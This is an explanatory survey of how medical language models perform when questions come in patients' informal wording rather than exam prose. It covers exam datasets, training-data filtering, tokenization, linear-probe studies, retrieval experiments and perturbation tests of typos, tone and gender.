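# Robustness of Medical AI to the Shift from Curated Text to Real Patient Communication

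## Curated medical text, patient messages and the shift between them

Robustness to patient language is the degree to which a medical AI system keeps giving correct advice when a question arrives in a patient's own words instead of the edited prose of a textbook or an exam. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn to predict text. Developers build them in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's internal weights until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of writing. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, more targeted set of examples, such as medical questions with approved answers. *Beyond MedQA* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of language models in clinical decision-making, distinguishes fine-tuning from reinforcement learning, where a reward function or human preferences score the model's answers and a reference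 answer is optional.

Some medical models are trained only on clean text. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) includes PubMedBERT and BioBERT among its baselines. PubMedBERT was trained only on abstracts and full papers in PubMed, the index of biomedical research, while BioBERT was trained first on Wikipedia and a collection of books, then on PubMed. General-purpose chatbots, by contrast, get much of their pretraining text from the open web, including forum threads and comment sections, so their training data contains many examples of people describing symptoms informally. Whether they answer questions written in that language as well as questions written in textbook prose has to be measured, because it can't be determined from the training data alone.

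*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, conducted in late June 2026. It found that 34% of adults ever use a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons. Among all adults, 25% use one to figure out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use one to decide whether to go to a doctor. Clinicians call that last decision triage, which means working out how soon and where a person needs care. Under-triage is recommending less urgent care than the case requires, and over-triage is recommending more urgent care than it requires.

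Other surveys found similar rates of use, although over different periods. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), from the US health-policy research organisation KFF, reports that 32% had done so in the past year. A June poll by KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for health information at least once a month, up from 17% two years before, while the other 71% did so occasionally or never. In a late 2025 survey by West Health and Gallup, 58% of Americans who had asked AI about health in the previous 30 days had asked about physical symptoms.

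The largest figures come from OpenAI, reporting on its own product. *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day, that one in four of its more than 800 million regular users does so in a given week, and that over 5% of all messages are about healthcare. The report defines healthcare broadly, including questions about insurance bills, and also makes policy proposals. Even if the true figures are much lower, the volume is very large.

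### Edited sources and patient sources

Curated text is text that someone has edited, filtered or stripped of identifying details before it is given to a model. Textbooks and journal abstracts are obvious examples. Researchers have tested models mainly on exam questions, most often from the MedQA dataset.

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, built MedQA from real and mock medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions, averaging about 117 words each. The team shuffled the answer options and deleted one wrong option at random from each English question, leaving four, so blind guessing scores 25%. They also scanned 18 English textbooks into digital text for a model to search, then corrected misspellings.

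One of their sample questions concerns a 27-year-old man with pain on urination. It gives his temperature, blood pressure and pulse, the absence of tenderness over the kidneys, a urinalysis, a microscopy result and a negative culture, then asks for the most likely cause, which is chlamydia. Someone has already taken the history, examined the patient and sent the urine for testing. The question includes distractions, such as his mother's rheumatoid arthritis, but the reader can trust every line. A short case like this, usually written by a clinician and complete enough to support one answer, is called a vignette.

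MedMCQA is larger, with 193,155 questions from Indian postgraduate entrance exams and mock tests. They cover 21 subjects and are shorter, averaging about 13 words. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), which describes both exam sets, reproduces a MedMCQA question about which ultrasound finding is most strongly associated with an abnormal number of chromosomes. The question does not involve a patient. Pal and colleagues excluded questions that depended on an image or table. They repaired damaged entries with tools that included a spell checker, then ran the proofreading program Grammarly over every question, option and explanation while a person supervised the corrections. This must have removed most traces of any hurried typing in the raw material.

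Hospital records are among the less polished kinds of curated text. MIMIC, a research collection of de-identified records, includes laboratory values, diagnoses, medication lists and doctors' notes, and Xiao and colleagues note that much of this is redundant for any single clinical question. The notes can be as terse and abbreviated as a text message, but the clinicians who wrote them had already decided which of the patient's remarks to record.

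Patients write in their own words on clinic web portals, to chatbots and on forums. Portal messages and chatbot conversations are mostly private, so researchers have relied heavily on forums, particularly r/AskDocs, a section of Reddit where people post health questions and medical professionals reply after moderators have checked their credentials. The MedRedQA dataset pairs such posts with the verified experts' answers. *An Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models on Consumer Health Questions* (2024) tested five models on MedRedQA, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, and lists informal language as one of the dataset's particular difficulties.

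Forum posts are an imperfect stand-in for what people type to a chatbot. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort 18,707 consumer health queries from six public test sets. Of the queries that combined several kinds of objective data, such as laboratory values and imaging, 91.5% came from MedRedQA. People who write to doctors on a forum apparently include their results, which chatbot users may not do.

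### One case written three ways

An invented case makes these differences concrete, and it serves as the standing example in later sections. The patient has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has lodged in the arteries of the lung, usually after breaking away from a vein in the leg. It can kill quickly, and doctors can treat it if they look for it. As an exam vignette the case might run:

> A 58-year-old woman has a 1-day history of right-sided pleuritic chest pain and mild dyspnea on exertion. She has no fever, no cough and no history of trauma. She underwent left total knee arthroplasty 3 weeks ago. Which of the following is the most appropriate next step?

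The same woman, also invented, typing for herself:

> hi sorry to bother anyone. since yesterday ive had a stabbing pain on the right side of my chest when i breath in and im a bit puffed going up stairs. no temp no cough, havent knocked it or anything. im 58 female, had my left knee replaced 3 wks ago. can this wait for my dr or not

And once more, as she might easily have written it instead:

> hi sorry to bother anyone. since yesterday ive had a stabbing pain on the right side of my chest when i breath in and im a bit puffed going up stairs. no temp no cough, havent knocked it or anything. im 58 female. can this wait for my dr or not

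The vignette and the message that mentions the knee contain the same clinical facts in different registers, or wording suited to different situations. "Pleuritic" becomes a stabbing pain on breathing in, "dyspnea on exertion" becomes being puffed on the stairs, and "arthroplasty" becomes a new knee. The correct advice in both cases is to go to an emergency department now, because major leg surgery within the past few weeks makes a clot a serious possibility. A reply that told her to wait for her own doctor would be under-triage.

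The shorter message leaves out the operation, perhaps because she sees no connection between her knee and her chest pain. The symptoms she does describe could come from a pulled muscle, inflammation of the lining of the lung, the start of a chest infection, or a clot. A careful adviser would still not tell her to wait, since new chest pain with breathlessness can have dangerous causes. But the best reply now starts by asking whether she has had a recent operation, a long journey or a swollen leg, and asks her to be seen the same day if she cannot rule those out.

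### Wording, case mix and missing information

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a model and the data it meets in use. Let x be the message and y the correct advice, in the sense of the best advice that the message supports. Any collection of cases has a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the frequency of each message together with each correct answer. An exam has one such distribution and an inbox of patient messages has another. Shift means that they differ:

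P_exam(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

If f(x) is the model's advice for message x, its accuracy on a collection is the probability that f(x) = y for a case picked at random from it. An exam score therefore applies to patient messages only to the extent that the two distributions agree, and they can differ in several ways.

When only the wording changes, the vignette and the message that mentions the knee are two values of x with the same y. Moving from exams to patient messages changes P(x), because sentences about being puffed are rare in board exams and common in real life, but the correct answer to a given set of facts stays the same. If a model sends the woman in the vignette to hospital and tells the woman in the message to wait, the model is at fault, because both texts contained the information it needed. This is purely a robustness failure, since the change in wording preserved the meaning.

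A change in the mix of cases changes P(y), so some kinds of correct answer become more common and others rarer. This can raise or lower a model's overall score even if its accuracy on each kind of case stays the same. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model gives correct advice in 90% of routine cases and 60% of emergencies. It scores 75% on an exam in which half the cases are emergencies, and 88.5% on an inbox in which 5% are emergencies. It gives wrong advice in 40% of emergencies in both settings.

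Real mixes do differ this much. In the test sets that Rajkomar and colleagues examined, managing a chronic disease was the purpose of 5.5% of queries, whereas chronic conditions were the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in a US national survey. (Office visits are only a proxy for what people ask chatbots, who may well take a different set of worries to a machine.)

Case mix also affects how a model should answer an ambiguous message. In the earlier message without the operation, the details might be three times as likely to appear when there is a clot as when there is not. Clots might account for 30% of chest-pain cases in an exam, because exam writers favour them, but 2% in an inbox. These figures are also invented. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a clot given the same message would be 56% in the exam and about 6% in the inbox. A 6% chance is far too high to reassure the patient,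 though also far too low to diagnose a clot with confidence. A model that had learned the exam's frequencies would be badly calibrated for the inbox even if it interpreted the message correctly.

When a message leaves out relevant information, it supports a different best answer. Xiao and colleagues describe exam cases as having a "precise" background, dense with relevant facts, and contrast this with the incomplete background of a first consultation, where the doctor has to ask for the history and order the tests. Deleting the knee operation from the running example turns it from the first kind of case into the second. A reply that never raises a clot is still wrong about the woman's actual condition, but no specialist could have known about the operation from her message, and the most anyone could do was ask. A model that fails to ask has a real and possibly lethal defect in gathering information,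 which it would also have if she had written in flawless medical English. An error on the shorter message alone is therefore not evidence that informal language confused the model.

Real patient messages tend to differ from exam cases in all these respects at once. If a model scored 85% on MedQA and 65% on live messages, the two scores alone would not reveal how much of the drop was due to spelling, a different set of illnesses, or facts that patients left out. Better tolerance of typos would not help with missing facts. To isolate the effect of wording, an experimenter has to keep the case fixed and change only the prose.

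That is difficult because a patient's wording can itself be a medical finding. Andrew Bean, who studies AI systems at Oxford University, described an example in KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, an NPR story from 2026. Two people in an experiment told a chatbot about the same life-threatening condition. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot sent that person to the emergency room. The other gave a slightly different account without the phrase, and the chatbot advised taking aspirin and staying home. To a clinician, a headache worse than any before is a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. The second user therefore left out a fact, on the definitions above, though Bean's own explanation, word choice, is a fair description of what the users did. Anyone who rewrites vignettes into patient language to test a model needs a clinician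 to check the rewritten versions for lost facts like this.

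## How training on curated text can lead to errors on patient language

When a model gives the woman with the new knee worse advice for her own message than for the matching vignette, the cause must lie in how the model learned to handle text. There are four common explanations: developers filter informal writing out of training data, hospitals strip names and dates from records, misspellings break words into unfamiliar pieces, and models learn the patterns of exam questions along with the medicine. Experiments on medical models directly support only the last explanation, and that support has gaps. The other three are reasonable inferences from how developers prepare text.

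### Filters that remove informal writing

Developers who train a model on web text first discard much of it. To remove spam, pornography and machine-generated filler, they use lists of banned words or a classifier that scores each page by its resemblance to writing they trust, such as Wikipedia. A forum post that names body parts bluntly and ignores punctuation could be removed by either filter.

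Two older audits measured the side effects of such filtering. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, the cleaned web crawl Google built to train its T5 model. Google's filter dropped every page containing a word from a list of obscene or offensive terms. They found that it removed pages in African American English and Hispanic-aligned English at several times the rate for pages in white-aligned English. Many of the removed pages were not pornographic, and some were about medicine and health. A year later Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt a quality classifier of the kind OpenAI had described for GPT-3 and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. The classifier gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas.

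If filtering causes errors on patient language, the errors should be worst for the dialects that filters remove most, and they should persist even when the spelling is perfect. A model that had rarely seen "puffed" used to mean short of breath, for example, would lack knowledge that only broader training data could supply. But both audits measured only which text passed a filter, not the errors of models trained on that text, and the corpora they describe date from around 2020. Enough forum writing passes the filters for today's chatbots to imitate it fluently, so it is hard to believe that they make errors because they have hardly seen informal English. It remains plausible that they make errors because some groups' ways of describing illness are scarce in the data.

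### Records without names, dates and places

Hospital notes contain some of what exams leave out, but hospitals can rarely share them as written. Under one option in the US privacy rules, a hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifier before releasing records, including names, most places smaller than a state, and every part of a date except the year. Some research databases instead shift all of a patient's dates by the same random amount, which keeps the intervals between events but not their actual dates. Software that removes surnames can also delete parts of medical terms by mistake, such as the "Parkinson" in Parkinson's disease.

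The woman in the running example wrote that her operation was "3 wks ago", a phrase that de-identification leaves in place. Had she written "had my knee done on the 14th", the model would have needed today's date to calculate that she was still in the weeks when clots are most likely. Scrubbed notes give a model few examples of this calculation to train on. De-identification can therefore be expected to cause errors in messages where the right advice depends on a date, a place or a named person, but there is no reason to expect it to cause errors with slang or typos.

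If de-identification causes errors, it should also mainly affect models that learned much of their medicine from hospital records. General chatbots are also trained on web text, which is full of dates and names. An experimenter could easily test the idea by writing the same case once with an interval and once with a calendar date. Without such a test, de-identification is a plausible explanation for errors in a few specialised systems but a weak one for errors in the chatbots most patients use.

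### Misspellings and tokens

Language models take in text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the pairs that occur together most often in a large sample. A common word ends up as one token, while a rare string stays in several. The exact pieces differ between models, but a misspelling might split like this:

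> pneumonia → pneumonia
>
> pnumonia → pn + um + onia

The single token appears in thousands of training passages about fever, cough and antibiotics. The three-piece sequence appears far less often, so the model has to infer from the pieces and the surrounding words that it refers to the same illness.

On this account, misspellings should do damage mainly in rare, important words, and correcting the spelling should remove it. Many everyday slips would do no harm. The patient's "breath in" for "breathe in" creates no unusual tokens because "breath" is a common word, and any web-trained model has seen "haven't" without its apostrophe many times. Misspelling the blood thinner apixaban as "apixiban" seems riskier. But the correct names of many drugs also split into several tokens, and models still learn to use them, so splitting alone can't be enough to make a model fail.

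An experiment that adds typos to a case can show that misspelling changes a model's answers, but not that token splitting is the reason. Typos also make a message look hurried or less educated, and the model may have learned to respond differently to such messages. Separating the two explanations would take something like comparing misspellings that disrupt tokenization with equally noticeable ones that don't.

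### Habits learned from exam questions

Medical exam writers follow conventions. They include each detail either because it matters or as a deliberate distraction, use stock phrases for familiar conditions, and always list the right answer among the options. A model trained on thousands of exam questions can score well partly by learning which answers tend to go with which phrases. If a model does this, its accuracy should fall when questions break these conventions, even if the medical content is unchanged and the questions are written in flawless medical English.

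In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. In March and April 2025, they gave six models the original and modified versions of each question and prompted them to reason step by step. A model that had worked out the diagnosis should pick the new option, because the diagnosis was no longer listed.

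All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 26 and 37 percentage points, though the paper's text and table differ on which of the three lost how much. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which their developers trained to reason at length before answering, lost the least. The estimates are rough because there were only 68 questions, and the interval around DeepSeek-R1's 9-point loss runs from about 3 to 19 points.

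Bedi and colleagues read the drops in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching. That is probably part of the explanation, but the altered questions are also harder. A model can answer the original by picking the best of four options, but to choose "none" it has to be confident that every remaining option is wrong. People might also do worse on the altered questions, and the study had no human comparison. In real exams, "none of the above" may also be unlikely to be correct, in which case a model that avoids it has learned a different exam habit from matching symptoms to diagnoses.

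No study has exactly repeated the earlier test on models released in 2026. The closest is *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 models, the newest being GPT-5.2, from December 2025. On difficult published cases from the *JAMA* journals, GPT-5.2 chose the right answer 78.5% of the time when it appeared beside three wrong ones. When "None of the Above" replaced the right answer, GPT-5.2 picked that option only about half the time and a wrong diagnosis otherwise, so the problem had not gone away by the end of 2025. The size of the drop is less certain, because Guo and colleagues do not report having a clinician check the altered questions. In the earlier study, that check removed about a third of the sampled questions. If a similar share of the questions in *CLEAR* still had a defensible answer among the "wrong" options, some of the answers counted as errors were defensible.

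*CLEAR* also reports a result that challenges the pattern-matching explanation. GPT-5.2 chose the escape option about half the time when it was worded "None of the Above", 25% of the time when it was worded "I don't know", and 20% when it was worded "I need assistance". The wording shouldn't matter if a model fails only because the familiar answer is missing. Guo and colleagues suspect the training stage in which human raters reward helpful-sounding replies, which could teach a model to give an answer when it should hold back. This is untested, because they studied only models that had already been through this kind of tuning. The possibility still matters for patients, because a model answering the woman who leaves out her operation needs to say that it can't yet tell.

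*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested a different change on twelve models, some from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It removed the answer options, and another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each free-text answer matched the official one. Mean accuracy on 2,576 questions fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least about 24 percentage points. The judge seems reliable, since an independent expert agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts.

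Lucky guesses explain little of this. If a model knew the answer to a share k of the questions and guessed blindly among four options on the rest, its score would be

k + (1 − k)/4

Setting that equal to 82.3% gives k = 76.4%, so guessing accounts for about 6 of the 31 lost points. Models could still gain substantially by ruling out options they know to be wrong. Some exam questions also make little sense without their options, particularly those that ask "which of the following" is most typical of a disease, since several free-text answers might be medically reasonable. The loss therefore overstates the gaps in the models' medical knowledge. It does show that multiple-choice scores depend heavily on having the correct answer in view, and patients don't provide a list of possible answers.

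The most extreme exam habit a model can learn is memorising the questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for this by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to write the question. Qwen 3.7 Plus produced a match 26.8% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model tested, did so 9.3% of the time. A match can come from inference as well as memory, because four distinctive options can reveal a lot about the question. On average, models scored 7.4 points higher on questions they could rebuild than on those they couldn't, and the gap grew to 14.5 points when they answered without the options. But most questions, between 56% and 71% depending on the model, were ones the model answered correctly but could not rebuild. Memorisation may therefore inflate exam scores a little, but it can't account for most of a model's score.

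All three experiments changed the answer options but left the patient's story in the examiner's words. They are good evidence that models rely on the format of exams, but they don't directly test whether "pleuritic" works as a cue where "stabbing pain when i breath in" does not. Testing that requires rewording the case.

### Whether the knowledge is missing or poorly used

A model that answers a reworded case incorrectly may have no link between the patient's words and the medical facts, or it may have the link but fail to use it when writing a reply. Broader training data would be the natural remedy for a missing link. If the link already exists, better prompting or rewriting the patient's message might be enough.

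One way to investigate is to look inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that an experimenter trains on those numbers while leaving the model itself untouched. For a statement x with hidden state h(x), the probe computes a weighted sum:

s(x) = w · h(x) + b

The experimenter chooses the weights w and the constant b so that correct medical statements get high scores and incorrect ones get low scores. If a probe this simple can separate them, the hidden state contains information about whether a statement is correct.

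The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct statement scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one:

AUROC = P(s(correct) > s(incorrect))

A probe with an AUROC of 0.78 would rank the correct statement above the incorrect one in about 78 of 100 random pairs. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

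Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, used probes to separate changes in wording from other kinds of change. They paired each of 500 MedQA questions once with its correct answer and once with a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four registers: textbook prose, plain patient language, clinical shorthand, and colloquial text with lowercase letters and fillers such as "tbh". This produced 4,000 versions. The team asked four small models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B) whether each answer was medically correct, and recorded the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model replied. The last number in each model's name is its number of parameters, or adjustable weights, in billions.

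The team trained the probes on 400 of the questions and tested them on the other 100, all in textbook prose. The probes reached a mean AUROC of 0.775. The team then changed one thing at a time.

| What differed from the probe's training text | Mean change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | −0.03 |
| Register, with the same MedQA facts | −0.10 |
| Exam collection: MMLU-medical | −0.12 |
| Exam collection: MedMCQA | −0.21 |

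Rewording lowered the probes' performance about half as much as moving to MedMCQA, where they did little better than chance. The difference in format between MedMCQA's short factual questions and MedQA's long vignettes does not seem to explain the larger drop. When Mishra and colleagues had 100 MedMCQA items rewritten as vignettes with the answers held fixed, AUROC went from 0.561 to 0.559. By elimination, they suspect the way MedMCQA's wrong answers were constructed, but they did not test this.

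The register result held up under several checks. When the team shuffled the "correct" and "incorrect" labels, the probe's performance fell to chance. When Gemini 3 Flash did the rewriting instead of Claude, the mean drop was 0.08. The size of the drop does depend on which layer of the model the probe reads. It ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 under different rules for choosing the layer, so 0.10 is nearer the low, favourable end.

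Clinical shorthand caused the largest drop in all four models, and plain patient language caused the smallest in three of them. Unfamiliarity fits this pattern better than informality does, since clinical notes are written by professionals. Mishra and colleagues measured how unpredictable each register was to a language model and found that less predictable registers had larger drops. Hospital notes are mostly private, so web training data may contain less text like "58F s/p L TKA" than descriptions of a sore knee.

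They then trained a probe on a mixture of all four registers. AUROC rose by an average of 0.061 on the three registers other than textbook prose, and fell by no more than 0.03 on textbook prose. The gains were largest on clinical shorthand, at 0.122 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.127 for Llama 3 8B. The language models were unchanged, so the information that the new probe picked up was already in their hidden states, and the textbook-trained probe had missed it. This is the best evidence that in small models some of the knowledge remains when the register changes but is not detected. However, a probe trained on patient language alone did as well as the mixed one, with an AUROC of 0.728 against 0.729 averaged over the four registers.

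Claude's artificial patient messages could be tidier than real ones, so the team also tested 84 unedited questions that the public had posted on r/AskDocs, taken from MedRedQA. They derived the correct claims from verified clinicians' replies. The textbook-trained probe reached 0.695 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.680 on Llama 3 8B, close to its results on the artificial messages. It fell to 0.606 on Gemma 3 4B and to 0.542 on Gemma 2 2B, the latter barely above chance. The forum questions differ from exam cases in topic and completeness as well as wording, so the low scores can't be attributed to wording. The two higher scores are more informative because the signal persisted despite all of these differences.

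A probe can find information that the model never uses when it writes an answer. Mishra and colleagues came closest to measuring use when they took the model's probability of replying "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. On the two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, this probability ranked statements about as well as the probe did, and its performance dropped less when the register changed (0.063 against 0.095). So there is no sign that lay wording stopped these two models from using information they had encoded.

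But they were judging an answer that someone else had supplied. Recognising that "pulmonary embolism" fits a message about stabbing chest pain is easier than producing it unprompted, as a chatbot must. The probes also tended to reject correct statements that contained an explicit negation, which matters for messages like "no temp no cough, havent knocked it". All four models are small and, by late 2026, old. Much larger models could plausibly do better on every register, but these results don't show whether they would.

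### Whether more medical text helps

Training a model on more medical text may not fix these errors. Extra textbooks and journal papers would not teach it how patients talk, and extra exam questions could strengthen the exam habits described above.

The experiment that hid the answer options offers weak evidence of the second problem. MedGemma 4B and MedGemma 27B, versions of Google's Gemma models with additional medical training, had the largest losses, at 40.0 and 37.6 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the options. But on MedBullets, a newer set of board-style cases, MedGemma 4B lost 28.4 points, close to the average, while the general-purpose Qwen 3.5 9B lost 35.3. The study also didn't include the ordinary Gemma models on which Google built MedGemma, so its results can't separate the effect of medical training from traits shared by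 all Gemma models. A proper test would compare a medical model with the general model it was built on, using the same cases written in exam prose and retold by patients.

Another approach, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), adds medical text without training the model. A program searches a library for passages related to the user's question and pastes them into the prompt. A group at Pennsylvania State University tested this on questions from the "Diagnose-a-thon", a week-long contest the university held for its students, staff and faculty in autumn 2024. *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest. Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the paper at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

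In the 2025 account, 34 students and staff put 212 real or imagined health questions to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3 8B. Nine physicians divided the replies among themselves and rated 76% of them as at least average in validity. Questions from people writing as patients and from people writing as medical professionals received the same median validity score, 4 out of 5. This is mildly reassuring about lay wording, but the two groups asked different things. The questions were also not an ordinary sample, because the organisers offered $1,000 to the participant whose entries drew the most harmful replies.

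For the retrieval test, the team built a library of textbooks, clinical guidelines and research articles from a medical school's curriculum. Their program cut the library into chunks of 1,000 tokens, found the five chunks most similar to each question, and added them to the prompt. Seven evaluators, most of them medical students or residents, then compared replies generated with and without the added text, without knowing which were which.

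They mostly preferred the replies without retrieval, choosing them in 136 of 140 cases for Gemini 1.5 Pro and in all 6 for Llama 3 8B. They also chose them in 17 of 27 cases for GPT-4o, but for GPT-3.5 they chose the replies with retrieval in 22 of 39. Neither GPT difference was statistically significant. Two-thirds of the comparisons involved Gemini, so the overall result largely reflects one model from 2024.

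The result may reflect the quality of the search as much as the value of the textbooks. The program matched questions to passages by the similarity of their text, and a message about being "a bit puffed going up stairs" may not closely resemble the chapter on pulmonary embolism. It also used a small text-matching model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, that by default reads only the first 256 word pieces of a passage, so the matching may have ignored most of each passage. Five poorly chosen textbook pages could easily lead a model to answer a question worse than it would have without them. Mingole and colleagues did not test whether better retrieval would have reversed the preference.

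In *Does Domain-Specific Retrieval Augmented Generation Help LLMs Answer Consumer Health Questions?*, four open models also did better without retrieval than with it. The questions came from the part of the MedQuAD dataset that covers diabetes, digestive and kidney disease, which is drawn from a US government health website. They are much tidier than a patient's message, so the result suggests that retrieval can make answers worse even when the question is clearly worded.

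## Typos, tone and formatting that leave the medical facts unchanged

To find out whether surface wording affects a model's advice, researchers run perturbation experiments. They take a message, change one feature such as the spelling, give the model both versions, and compare the advice. With typos added, the message from the woman with the new knee might begin like this:

> hi sory to bother anyone. since yesteday ive had a stabing pain on the rihgt side of my chest when i breath in

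The medical facts are all still there, so the right advice is still to go to an emergency department now.

Comparing a chatbot's advice on original and rewritten messages requires care because its output is partly random, and the advice can differ between two runs on identical text. Researchers also often use a language model to rewrite the messages, and it may alter the facts along with the tone.

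### Nine changes to patient messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tested four models: GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and the medical model Palmyra-Med 20B. They used 147 posts from r/AskDocs and 61 messages from OncQA, which pairs questions to an oncology team with short records that GPT-4 wrote for invented cancer patients. They left out cases where the patient's sex matters medically, such as ovarian cancer. Because the forum posts were already informal, the experiment mostly measured the effect of making patients' messages messier, not the full shift from exam prose to patient language.

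A simple program made five of the nine changes. It turned full stops into exclamation marks, put the text in capitals, put it in lower case, added random spaces, or added random typos. Llama 3 8B made the other four. It swapped the patient's gender, removed signs of gender, added hedges such as "maybe" and "I think" (uncertain language), or added exclamations and intensifiers such as "wow" and "really" (colourful language).

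The models answered each message in free text. Llama 3 8B then read the replies and recorded whether each one advised the patient to manage at home, whether it advised seeing a clinician, and whether it recommended a medical resource such as a blood test or a referral. To allow for ordinary variation, the team ran every message three times and subtracted the rate at which advice changed between runs on the unaltered text. The figures below are for the question of managing at home and give the increase above this run-to-run variation, in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

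| Change to the message | Advice changed in either direction | Advice changed to managing at home | Advice changed to managing at home when clinicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
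| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The last column covers only the cases with a trusted clinician's answer, about 80% of OncQA and 60% of the forum posts.

Colourful language had the largest effect. It also changed advice about visiting a clinician by 5.4 points and advice about resources by 6.9, compared with 3.1 and 0.9 for typos. About half of its effect on self-management was in the dangerous direction of advising people who needed care to stay at home.

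Typos changed the advice about 7 points more often than a rerun did, but they increased advice to stay home by only 1.0 point, with a margin of 2.6 points either way, so the increase could be zero. MIT News, in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, described a 7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions for all nine changes. The paper's figures don't support that, because the 7 points include changes in both directions. Writing in lower case may be the bigger worry. It changed advice slightly less often than typos did, but most of the extra changes seem to have been towards staying home, and many people type in lower case.

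Gourabathina and colleagues also report that overall accuracy did not change. Errors that gave patients too little care increased, so other errors must have decreased by a similar amount. A test that reported only accuracy would have missed the problem.

These effects could well be larger than those of the typos patients actually make. The program inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions, chosen at random, which is roughly one typo in every six words. This produced strings such as "pastV feWw days" and "somekthing". People more often swap two letters or drop one, and many of the resulting misspellings appear in models' training data.

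A check in the paper's appendix raises a more serious doubt. The main experiment set temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to 0.7. The team repeated part of the work at temperature 0, where a model should answer the same text in nearly the same way every time. They treated the rate of change for unaltered messages as zero and reported that altered messages changed the advice 24% of the time on average. But their table also lists 24% for unaltered messages, so the text and the table can't both be right. If the table is correct, typos and colourful language had almost no effect at temperature 0, adding only 0.8 and 1.5 points to the rate of change in self-management advice, while swapping gender added 8.5.

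### Differences between women and men

After the program added extra spaces, the models' error rate was about 7 points higher for female patients than for male ones. Most of the nine changes altered advice about visiting a clinician more often for women than for men, and more often led the models to wrongly advise women against a visit. In several conditions, advice about managing at home changed more often for men, but the models still wrongly told more women than men to stay home.

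These comparisons involve different people with different complaints, so gender may not be the cause. The gender swap is a cleaner test because it changes nothing else in the message. It changed self-management advice by 7.8 points, which is good evidence that the models responded to gender where it should have made no difference. However, this figure pools swaps from female to male and from male to female, so it does not show which group lost care.

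The team also removed gender from the messages and asked each model to guess it. The most accurate, Llama 3 8B, was right 55% of the time, little better than chance. Yet the models' advice differed between patients they guessed were female and those they guessed were male, much as it differed between actual women and men. GPT-4 recommended urgent action for none of the OncQA patients it guessed were female. Since the guesses barely matched real gender, the guessed groups must differ in some other way. Perhaps the models associate milder complaints with women.

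### Simulated conversations

Gourabathina and colleagues tested diagnosis separately, using 1,333 exam and dermatology cases and an adapted version of CRAFT-MD, a framework in which one model plays the patient and another plays the doctor. They applied seven of the nine changes, leaving out uncertain and colourful language because clinicians had written the cases. Each change lowered diagnostic accuracy, by 5.2 to 9.1 points.

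Accuracy fell by an average of 7.5 points when models read the altered case directly and by 7.6 points after a conversation of several turns, so the figures don't support the paper's conclusion that conversation makes the problem worse. The losses were also suspiciously similar across the different changes. GPT-4 played the patient, with instructions to answer in short, layperson-friendly sentences, so it had probably removed most of the typos and capitals before they could affect the diagnosis. Yet accuracy still fell by 6.5 points with typos and 8.0 with capitals, which suggests a cause shared by all the altered runs, separate from the changes themselves. The reported number of outputs implies one run per case in each condition, so there were no repeat runs of the unaltered cases to check this. The self-management results are better evidence because they did include such repeat runs.

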